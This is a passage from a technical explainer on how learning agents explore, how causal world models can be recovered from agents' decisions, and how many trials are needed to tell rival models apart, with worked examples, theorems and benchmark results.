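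Reasoning can sometimes replace the missing experiment. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refined the idea for players who know something about their opponents' payoffs. If the firm knows that a price war would cost the rival more than the rival could gain, the firm can dismiss the threat without testing it. Such reasoning doesn't help the agent with the levers, because levers have no interests to reason about.

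An agent can therefore learn to predict what will happen if it goes on as it is without learning what other actions would do. Let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi_\xi$ be the same quantity according to the agent's beliefs $\xi$, which average over its candidate models. For a Bayesian agent that follows $\pi$ and has the true model in its class,

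$$V^\pi_\xi - V^\pi_\mu \to 0$$

with probability 1. This holds only for the policy the agent is following. The short-sighted agent predicts its own earnings of 0.5 per round perfectly and underestimates the right lever by almost half.

The agent is like a robot that learns only from someone else's demonstrations, except that the agent provides the demonstrations itself. Positivity fails for every action the agent has stopped taking.

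### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Even AIXI, the most powerful Bayesian agent that theorists usually consider, may never learn the truth. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gives a positive prior probability to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program could simulate, and typically favours those with short programs. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, because this calculation needs unlimited computation. The theory assumes that AIXI has it, so neither a shortage of computing power nor a missing candidate environment can explain its failures.

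The length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice hardly matters, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such guarantee exists for AIXI by constructing a prior that makes it follow almost any chosen policy.

Choose a computable policy $\pi$, however silly, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays zero forever after the agent first departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The *dogmatic prior* is

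$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the odds of $\nu$ against $\xi$ are 100 to 1. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. Departing from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most 1/101, even if it earns the maximum reward under $\xi$. Following $\pi$ is therefore best whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from it.

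Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with this prior will follow $\pi$ and earn an average of 1/3 per bit, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. AIXI gives the true environment a positive probability throughout.

The result has exceptions. AIXI abandons $\pi$ if it expects almost no reward from it, since it then has little to lose. An agent that cares only about the next reward learns to predict the sequence, because threats about future rewards don't deter it. Short-sightedness helps here, although it kept the agent from the better lever. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally if their planning horizon keeps growing and they consider only fully observed environments in which every state can be reached from every other, which rules out a permanent hell.

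Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such a prior is unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that programs in the chosen language can be translated into a standard language and back using few extra bits. The rigged language can meet this requirement if $\pi$ is simple. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, running an ordinary program in the rigged language takes only seven extra bits, and translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as a program for $\pi$. The proposal also leaves open which standard language to use.

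An ordinary-looking prior can also end exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always yields a reward of 1/2, while the other yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to the change never coming. If the agent discounts each step by 10%, the uncertain action is worth trying at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the change will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again and would miss a change at step 150.

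### Ways to make an agent explore

An *optimistic* agent acts as if the best model it still considers plausible were true. In the lever problem, it might keep pulling right until the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis falls below 1%. That takes four more failures than successes, which happens with probability 1/256 if the lever is good. Optimism works when the data can eventually rule out models that are too optimistic. Cohen and colleagues note that it has guarantees only in a restricted set of environments. If the class contains every computable environment, some model always predicts that the next untried action leads to endless reward.

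*Thompson sampling* draws one model at random from the posterior and acts on it for a while before drawing again. At the levers, the agent would pull right with probability 40% at first, 14% after one failure and 4% after two. The probability never reaches zero, so if the right lever is good, the agent always returns to it eventually. Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture, and the agent will usually depart from $\pi$ when acting on it. If hell doesn't follow, the agent learns that the threat was false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI's framework to several learning agents, repeats that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from acting optimally and suggests adding Thompson sampling.

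Another approach is to reward knowledge directly. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent that ignores ordinary reward and maximises expected information gain. Under the dogmatic prior, departing from $\pi$ would mainly reveal whether hell is real, an expected gain of about 0.08 bits, while following $\pi$ reveals nothing about it. This agent would therefore have a reason to test the threat.

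An earlier design sought observations with high entropy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such agents, much as the television distracted the curious agents. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, a source of random observations stopped the entropy-seeking agents from exploring, but the agent that maximised information gain ignored it.

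The opposite failure is also possible. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes agents that choose actions to make their observations less surprising. If nothing else guided them, they would look for a dark, quiet room. The usual remedy is to give the agent a goal and a separate bonus for the information it expects to gain at the next step. Levine presents this bonus as a less computationally demanding substitute for the long-range planning that would lead an ideal reward maximiser to value information.

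Two theoretical agents, BayesExp and Inq, seek both information and reward. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Both start with a prior of finite entropy, so they have only a finite amount to learn and exploration becomes rare. They base exploration on expected information gain because exploring at random is not enough in general. For example, an agent that takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may never discover something that is visible only at very rare moments.

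Thompson sampling and BayesExp are *weakly asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every computable environment, their average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version, in which the shortfall itself goes to zero, as impossible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq achieves it if the agent's planning horizon is bounded.

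### What full exploration costs

Both kinds of optimality compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per round and finds a door that leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 per round forever. A Bayesian agent that maximises reward opens the door only if the good outcome has a probability above one half. An asymptotically optimal agent has to open it eventually, even if that probability is one in a million, because if the door does lead to the good outcome, never opening it would mean a permanent loss. If the agent ends up with 0 forever, it is in a *trap*, a state from which it cannot return, but it still counts as optimal because no action available to it earns more.

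Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. For the strong form of optimality, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because its designers cannot exclude any of them in advance.
2. The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent never gets to a point where near-maximal rewards continue forever.
3. It follows that the agent tries everything. Take any plan that a program could carry out, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carried out the plan in that situation only ten times. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the eleventh attempt and then pays the maximum forever. The agent would have the same experiences there and would also stop at ten, passing up the maximum reward each time the situation recurred. It would not be optimal in that environment,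 which contradicts the first premise.
4. Destruction remains within reach. Some situation keeps recurring in which a plan of fixed length would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.
5. The agent carries out this plan again and again, and its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, it is below 1% after 500 attempts.

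The agent can avoid destruction only if the fourth premise stops being true and it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weakly optimal agents. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even if the true environment contains a heaven.

"Incapacitated" is a broad term that would cover even an agent that permanently fenced off the only cliff in its world, though that agent might have lost nothing of value. Cohen and colleagues reply that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of self-destruction would be a severe restriction, since even a pen can be dangerous. The theorem also gives no time limit for the destruction, so it could come very late.

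The first premise is the most open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful. Few people would call that irrational. The theorem is best read as an argument against demanding asymptotic optimality, as Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude.

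### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state. It can then recover from any mistake, and enough exploration finds the best policy safely. The assumption can be reasonable for a game or a simulator with a reset button. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed under it may fail catastrophically in a real environment, because the assumption rules out catastrophe. A person can also make an environment recoverable, as parents do when they let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. To do this, the person must already know which mistakes are irreversible.

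A mentor can supply such knowledge during exploration. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from watching, it lets a mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward according to its beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's model classes include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that its prior has finite entropy and that its planning horizon is bounded.

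In a test of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other three agents favours Mentee, since only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. But the test does show that an agent can outperform a mentor who is safe and otherwise unskilled.

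Mentee's guarantee has two gaps. The agent can still enter a trap, either while exploring, which is only as safe as the mentor, or while seeking reward, if its model generalises badly. It also may never learn about actions the mentor doesn't take. Kosoy obtained a stronger result for fully observed environments with finitely many states. If the mentor always has some chance of taking the best action, an agent that copies only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state has finite total regret. This condition on the mentor is positivity again, with the mentor providing the variation.

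If the mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, a veto is simpler than handing over control. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a veto will always work. A mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because it never thinks of it, and then fail to recognise the danger when the agent proposes that sequence.

Without a mentor, designers can settle for a weaker goal, such as maximising expected reward under a carefully chosen prior. Such an agent may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. It then depends on its prior for everything it never tests. If departing from $\pi$ does lead to hell, the dogmatic prior protects the agent. Until the agent first departs from $\pi$, its experience is the same whether or not the threat is real.

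## What trained AI systems have learned about their environments

An agent with a dogmatic prior can predict everything that happens to it and still be wrong about what every action it avoids would do. Doing well at one routine is therefore weak evidence of a good world model, while doing well under many changed conditions is much stronger evidence and in some settings proves that the agent has one.

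Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a theorem Conant and Ashby published in 1970 proves only that some best controller of a system is a fixed function of the system's state. That function may be trivial, such as always doing the same thing, so the theorem does not show that every good controller must have a model of the system, although people often cite it for that claim. Richens and Everitt's own theorem connects good decisions to a causal model of the environment.

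### Reading a causal model from decisions

Suppose an agent that can't see the room bets on whether the lamp is lit. A correct bet on "lit" pays 3, a correct bet on "dark" pays 1, and a wrong bet pays nothing. The best bet is "lit" whenever the probability that the lamp is lit is above 1/4.

An experimenter announces a lottery. With probability $q$ someone will turn the switch on by hand, and otherwise someone will force the lamp off. If turning the switch on lights the lamp with probability $x$, the overall probability of light is $qx$, so the best bet changes from "dark" to "lit" at

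$$q = \frac{1}{4x}.$$

If the agent always bets as well as possible, the experimenter can learn the effect of an intervention from its bets alone, by raising $q$ from zero and noting the value at which the agent changes its bet. A change at about 0.28 means that $x$ is 0.9, as in the switch model, and a change at 0.5 means that $x$ is 0.5, as in the lamp and timer models.

Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step with different lotteries, each of which gives an equation for another unknown probability. It starts with the variables that directly affect the reward and works back through their causes. For almost all decision problems that meet the theorem's conditions, the best decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable upstream of the reward. The main conditions are:

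- The decision does not change the environment variables that the reward depends on. Betting on a lamp and diagnosing a patient meet this condition, but steering a robot does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If one bet were always best, the agent could make it without knowing anything.
- The agent learns which change has occurred and responds well without further training. An agent that had to detect the change by itself would need at least as much knowledge.
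- The changes include *local interventions* on every environment variable, and lotteries over them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, such as fixing it or reversing it. The variables must include all common causes, even those that the agent never observes.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the reward varies but not its average. Such a variable doesn't affect which decisions maximise the average reward. The theorem also covers only the causes of the reward. In the lamp model, the switch is an effect of the lamp, so bets on the lamp don't show how the switch responds to it.

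Real agents make mistakes, so the point where an agent switches bets gives only an approximate estimate of $x$. The two bets differ in expected payment by $4qx - 1$. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.05 can choose the wrong bet only where this difference is between -0.05 and 0.05. If $x$ is 0.9, the experimenter's estimate will fall between about 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions, including for rewards the agent was never trained on.

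The argument requires the experimenter to know the agent's rewards. An agent that believed $x$ was 0.5 and valued a correct bet on "lit" at 6.2 would also change its bet at 0.28. Levine notes that behaviour alone is generally consistent with many combinations of goal and world model, and that the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the recovered model internally.

The theorem also rests on a very strong premise, that the agent has low regret under interventions on every variable, including hidden ones. Testing an agent in a few new situations falls far short of showing this. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably encodes only part of the causal model, as Richens and Everitt expect, but the theorem does not identify which part.

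### Agents that pursue longer goals

A second theorem covers agents whose actions do change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can be given different goals in one fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal may consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability.

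The red button registers only 90% of the time, and an experimenter can estimate this rate by giving the agent a choice between two goals. One goal is for the lamp to come on at most $k$ times in 100 presses of red from the Off state, and the other is for it to come on more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 89 and "at most $k$" from 90 onwards. The change at 90 shows that the button works about 90 times in 100.

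Richens and colleagues show that this method recovers every transition probability of the environment. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and $\hat{P}$ is the recovered value, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A short calculation explains this form. One of the two goals always has probability at least 1/2, so whichever goal the agent picks must have probability at least $(1-\delta)/2$. In $m$ attempts, the number of successes has variance $mP(1-P)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this number is $t$ or more from its mean is at most $mP(1-P)/t^2$. Setting this bound equal to $(1-\delta)/2$ and solving for $t$ gives the furthest the agent's changeover can be from the mean. Dividing by $m$ then gives the formula, with $m$ in place of $n-1$.

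For the red button, the bound is 0.042 for a perfect agent whose goals have 101 sub-goals. It is the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent, if its goals have 1,001 sub-goals. Even a low success rate on long tasks therefore requires accurate knowledge. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, such as a rare accident, the bound at 101 sub-goals is about 0.0045. This is over four times the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy the theorem and know almost nothing about how likely the transition is.

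Short-sighted agents are another exception. If an agent cares only about the next state, even perfect behaviour puts no limit on any single transition probability. Suppose it is told to light the lamp at once and presses the red button rather than the green one. It only has to know which button is more likely to work, so it would make the same choice if red worked 90% of the time and green 50%, or if red worked 2% of the time and green 1%.

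Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became competent at longer goals. The agents had learned from records of random actions, which satisfy positivity, so the experiment shows that a competent agent's model can be extracted, but not that an agent could become competent with poorer data.

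### Randomness and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The limit comes from the method's use of either-or questions. An agent that answers each one by tossing a coin achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its answers reveal nothing about its environment.

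He also finds simpler questions that reduce the error faster. The experimenter can ask whether the agent would rather aim for one failure of the red button or for $r$ successes in a row, instead of asking about every possible count of successes. A perfect agent prefers 21 successes to one failure, because $0.9^{21}$ is about 0.109 and the probability of a failure is 0.1. But it prefers one failure to 22 successes, because $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.098. Those two answers place the button's reliability between about 0.897 and 0.901. For agents that don't randomise, the error with such questions falls roughly as $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

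Cifuentes proves that the result extends to partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. Pressing buttons at random will eventually bring about the required number of attempts, so the agent only has to make the right first choice, which requires knowing the probabilities. It may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the states. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a robot with a poor camera must learn what the camera misses.

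### Causes within a single state

A robot can know every transition probability without knowing the causal graph. Suppose its only action is to restart the room, after which the switch and the lamp agree as often as they do in the visitor's snapshots. The switch model and the lamp model then give the same transition probabilities, so the robot can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which model is true. It needs to know once somebody else holds the switch in place, because the two models then give different predictions for the lamp.

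If the robot could set the switch by itself, the probabilities for that action would distinguish the two cases. Transition probabilities therefore contain some causal information, but only about the actions in the model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in the same environment.

### When the training data fit two models

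These theorems imply that no way of processing the training data can guarantee good behaviour under some change if that behaviour requires causal knowledge the data do not contain.

Suppose half of all patients have a blood marker, half have a disease, and 90% have both or neither. The marker may cause the disease, or the disease may cause the marker. A drug then removes the marker from everyone. If the marker causes the disease, 10% of patients will be ill. If the disease causes the marker, half still will be. An AI system has to decide whether to give these patients a further treatment, which has a benefit of 1 for an ill patient and a harm of 0.5 for a healthy one. Treatment has an average net harm of 0.35 per patient in the first case and an average net benefit of 0.25 in the second.

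The training records look the same in both cases, so the trained system, like Yu's learner from demonstrations, must behave the same way in both. If it treats patients with probability $p$, the larger of its regrets, $0.35p$ and $0.25(1-p)$, is at least 0.146, whatever the system's size, design or training time. The ambiguity would have done no harm if the same treatment had been best in both cases.

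Data from a changed environment could show whether the disease affects the marker, even without new diagnoses. If a vaccine makes the disease less common and the marker then also becomes less common, the disease must affect the marker. Richens and Everitt give this as a reason that unlabelled data from a changed environment can help a classifier.

A prior assumption can also settle which causal model is correct, if the assumption is true. Assuming additive noise, for example, often leaves only one causal direction possible. Neural networks have *inductive biases*, tendencies to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others, which can play the same role even if no one has stated an assumption. If such a bias leads to good decisions under every relevant intervention, those decisions encode the causal model, even though the data alone could not identify it.

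The original records cannot correct a wrong assumption of this kind. Suppose the system assigns an 80% probability to the disease causing the marker and therefore treats everyone. Its expected regret under that assumption is only 0.07. But if the marker causes the disease, its regret is 0.35, more than twice the worst-case regret of choosing at random with the best $p$. A prior reduces the average loss over the cases to which it assigns high probability, but may increase the loss in the others.

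### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, acquires a useful inductive bias from prediction alone. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

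Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' paths, while Newton's laws explained them and also applied to other problems. To find out whether the transformer had learned something more like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues developed an *inductive bias probe*. They retrained the transformer on a small set of examples of a new task and looked at how it extrapolated to the rest. The correct output in each task was a simple function of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine motion in Newton's theory. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should give similar outputs for similar physical states. Across 100 such tasks with 100 examples each, the transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

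They then retrained the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. The formulas it found were nonsensical and changed with the sample. For one group of systems, the formula made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true physical state.

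One objection is that a planet's positions may not contain enough information to determine the force on it. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a planet ten times as heavy would feel ten times the force but follow nearly the same orbit. The comparison model received the masses directly, while the transformer had to infer them from the positions. This objection weakens the evidence from the force formulas, but it matters less for the force directions in our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each sequence, which removes the effect of a constant mass.

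A further test largely answers the objection. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths depend on both masses. They also made the task easier by giving the transformer two correct outputs from each orbit and asking it to predict the rest. The transformer still did poorly, and the recovered force was proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

The probe also tests only for a world model that the researchers name in advance, a limitation they acknowledge. In the main dataset, the simulated planets did not affect one another, so Kepler's ellipses predicted every orbit as well as Newton's laws did. Training did not reward the transformer for representing forces. A low score shows that it did not readily use Newton's quantities for new tasks, but it may have had some other accurate description of the orbits. Third, the probe measures how the network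 learns when retrained, which may differ from what it already represents. Vafa and colleagues chose this measure because people mostly use such networks by adapting them to new tasks.

Whether a transformer trained on the board game Othello appears to have learned the state of the board depends heavily on the test. Earlier researchers trained one on lists of moves and found the state of the board in its internal activity. When they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Vafa and colleagues used a different test and got less favourable results. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time, but on new tasks it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

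The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even though such boards can allow different moves later in the game. This corresponds to the first step of Moore's procedure for sorting a machine's states, before the procedure checks where each input leads. Networks with better probe scores also did better on tasks such as judging which player had more pieces.

These results don't contradict the theorems about agents, because the orbit transformer had one task and no one had shown that it could pursue many long goals or adapt to interventions. They show that excellent prediction on one kind of data does not by itself produce knowledge that transfers. The right built-in assumptions can help. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data by building Newton's laws of motion into the network.

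### AI systems as experimenters

The orbit transformer could not choose what to observe, but systems that act can look for the evidence they lack, and recent benchmarks test how well they do so. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but has to discover what the actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people need, so a system that tries everything at random scores very low even if it eventually wins.

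Scores rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the best AI model at the March release, scored 0.50% after the Foundation rescored the results in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its actions. It scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working record. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

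Both scores are strong evidence that a current system can discover unfamiliar rules by acting. The gap between them shows that performance depends on the whole system, including how it keeps track of earlier moves. The benchmark is easier than many real problems in that a player can start again after a mistake. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a system explores when some mistakes cannot be undone.

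A game score combines learning the rules with using them to win. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) separate the two with AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 environments and 129 tasks. A person or AI system first explores a small grid world freely, with no reward, and must then use what it has learned to predict hidden parts of a sequence, reach a goal or recognise that a rule has changed. Three leading AI models did worse than the 517 people tested, and giving the models more computation helped only in some environments. Those models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the comparison is out of date as a measure of the best systems. Testing learning separately is still useful because a system could win a game with a narrow routine but be unable to predict what would happen if a rule changed.

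Researchers have also tested which hypotheses a system considers. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that psychologists use with children. A machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the learner chooses which objects to try. Sometimes any one of these objects is enough, and sometimes two must be on it together. The models were good at finding the first kind of rule and much worse at finding the second, a bias adults share.

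Suppose the machine needs a particular pair of four objects to light up. Testing the objects one at a time produces no light and leaves all six pairs possible. A learner that considers only single causes will conclude that the machine is broken. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced this bias toward single causes by having the model explicitly propose many hypotheses and then eliminate them through experiments. ALDER and LLM-IDEA also leave part of the choice of experiment to a separate calculation.

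A language model can experiment even though most of its training consists of predicting text that other people wrote. *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how. The agents in the study learned by imitating records of an expert who first intervened on several variables to find out which ones mattered and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents could not intervene during training, but when they could afterwards, they found and used causal links that had never occurred in the records.

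An imitator can learn from the records how to discover the causal structure of a new environment, but not the structure itself. If Yu's demonstrator had tried the other action once and then kept whichever gave more reward, an imitator could have learned a strategy that works in both of Yu's environments, though it would still have to run the trial itself.

In some of the experiments, Lampinen and colleagues made two features coincide perfectly in the training records, so the records alone could not show which one mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict written explanations of the events could still generalise correctly, because the explanations supplied information that the observations lacked. Language models also applied experimental strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations. A model can therefore learn more from text written by people who have done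 experiments than from observations alone, though the text can only convey those people's findings and methods.

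## How fast evidence can separate rival models

Even an ideal experimenter needs a minimum number of trials to tell rival models apart. This minimum depends on how much the models' predictions differ.

### Evidence per trial

The likelihood ratios of independent trials multiply, so their logarithms add. If a trial has outcome $y$, the log-odds of the true model $m$ against a rival $m'$ change by $\ln\big(P_m(y)/P_{m'}(y)\big)$. The average change per trial is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the true model from the rival:

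$$\mathrm{KL}(P_m \,\|\, P_{m'}) = \sum_y P_m(y)\,\ln\frac{P_m(y)}{P_{m'}(y)}.$$

The unit is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. The divergence is zero if the two models give every outcome the same probability, and positive otherwise. The statistician Herman Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, describes the divergence as a measure of how fast the posterior probability of a false hypothesis approaches zero.

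Suppose the switch really does drive the lamp. Each time the visitor turns it on by hand, the log-odds of the switch model against either rival rise on average by

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to log-odds of $\ln 1000 = 6.91$, so a visitor who starts from even odds needs about 19 presses if the switch affects the lamp. If it does not, each press counts against the switch model by an average of $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511$ nats, so about 14 presses are enough. Fewer are needed because a dark lamp changes the odds by a factor of 5 and a lit one by only 1.8, and the lamp is dark more often when the switch does nothing.

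| Trial | True model | Rival | Nats per trial | Trials to reach 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | any | any | 0 | never |
| do(S = on) | switch | lamp or timer | 0.368 | 19 |
| do(S = on) | lamp or timer | switch | 0.511 | 14 |
| do(S = on) | lamp | timer | 0 | never |
| do(L = on) | lamp | switch or timer | 0.368 | 19 |
| do(L = on) | timer | lamp | 0.511 | 14 |

These figures are averages. If the switch drives the lamp, the odds have a 42% chance of reaching 1,000 to 1 or better after 19 presses, and a 96% chance after 40. If the lamp lit up every time, 12 presses would be enough. A visitor who starts at 1,000 to 1 against the switch model needs about 38 presses instead of 19 to become equally confident in it.

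Small differences between models take far more trials to detect. If turning on the switch raised the chance of light only from 0.50 to 0.51, each press would provide about 0.0002 nats of evidence, and the visitor would need about 35,000 presses. Halving the difference between two models roughly quadruples the number of trials.

### The fewest trials any strategy needs

A simple counting argument limits every strategy. Suppose there are $M$ possible models, each trial has at most $k$ outcomes, and the learner must name the true model with certainty. After $n$ trials it can have seen at most $k^n$ different sequences of outcomes, even if it chose each trial in light of the earlier ones. It needs a different sequence for each model, so $k^n$ must be at least $M$. In the worst case, then,

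$$n \ge \frac{\log M}{\log k}.$$

The panel of 20 switches and 20 lamps has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible wirings. If each lamp copies its switch perfectly and the visitor reads one lamp per trial, the bound is 62 trials. If the visitor reads all 20 lamps in each trial, the bound falls to 4, but the true minimum is 5. Four trials allow only 16 different on-off records, too few to distinguish 20 switches. Five are enough if the visitor gives each switch a different five-digit binary number and, in each trial, turns on the switches that have a 1 in the corresponding place. Each lamp's on-off record then gives the number of its switch.

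The counting bound can also be far too low. For the silent lock with a 20-digit binary combination, it gives 20 attempts, but the real number is about a million, because almost every attempt has the same outcome.

When outcomes are noisy, the learner also needs enough trials to overcome the noise. Suppose it may stop whenever it likes, but must name the wrong model with probability at most $\delta$, whichever candidate is true. For $\delta$ up to 1/2, the average number of trials satisfies

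$$\mathbb{E}_m[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta)}{I(m)}, \qquad I(m) = \max_{w}\,\min_{m' \ne m}\,\sum_e w_e\,\mathrm{KL}(P^e_m \,\|\, P^e_{m'}).$$

- $m$ is the true model, and $m'$ is any rival.
- $\tau$ is the number of trials the learner runs before it stops, and $\mathbb{E}_m[\tau]$ is its average when $m$ is true.
- $e$ is an available experiment, and $P^e_m$ gives the probabilities of its outcomes under model $m$.
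- $w_e$ is the share of trials that go to experiment $e$. The shares $w$ add up to 1.
- $\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. It equals $(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, which is 6.89 nats for $\delta = 0.001$.

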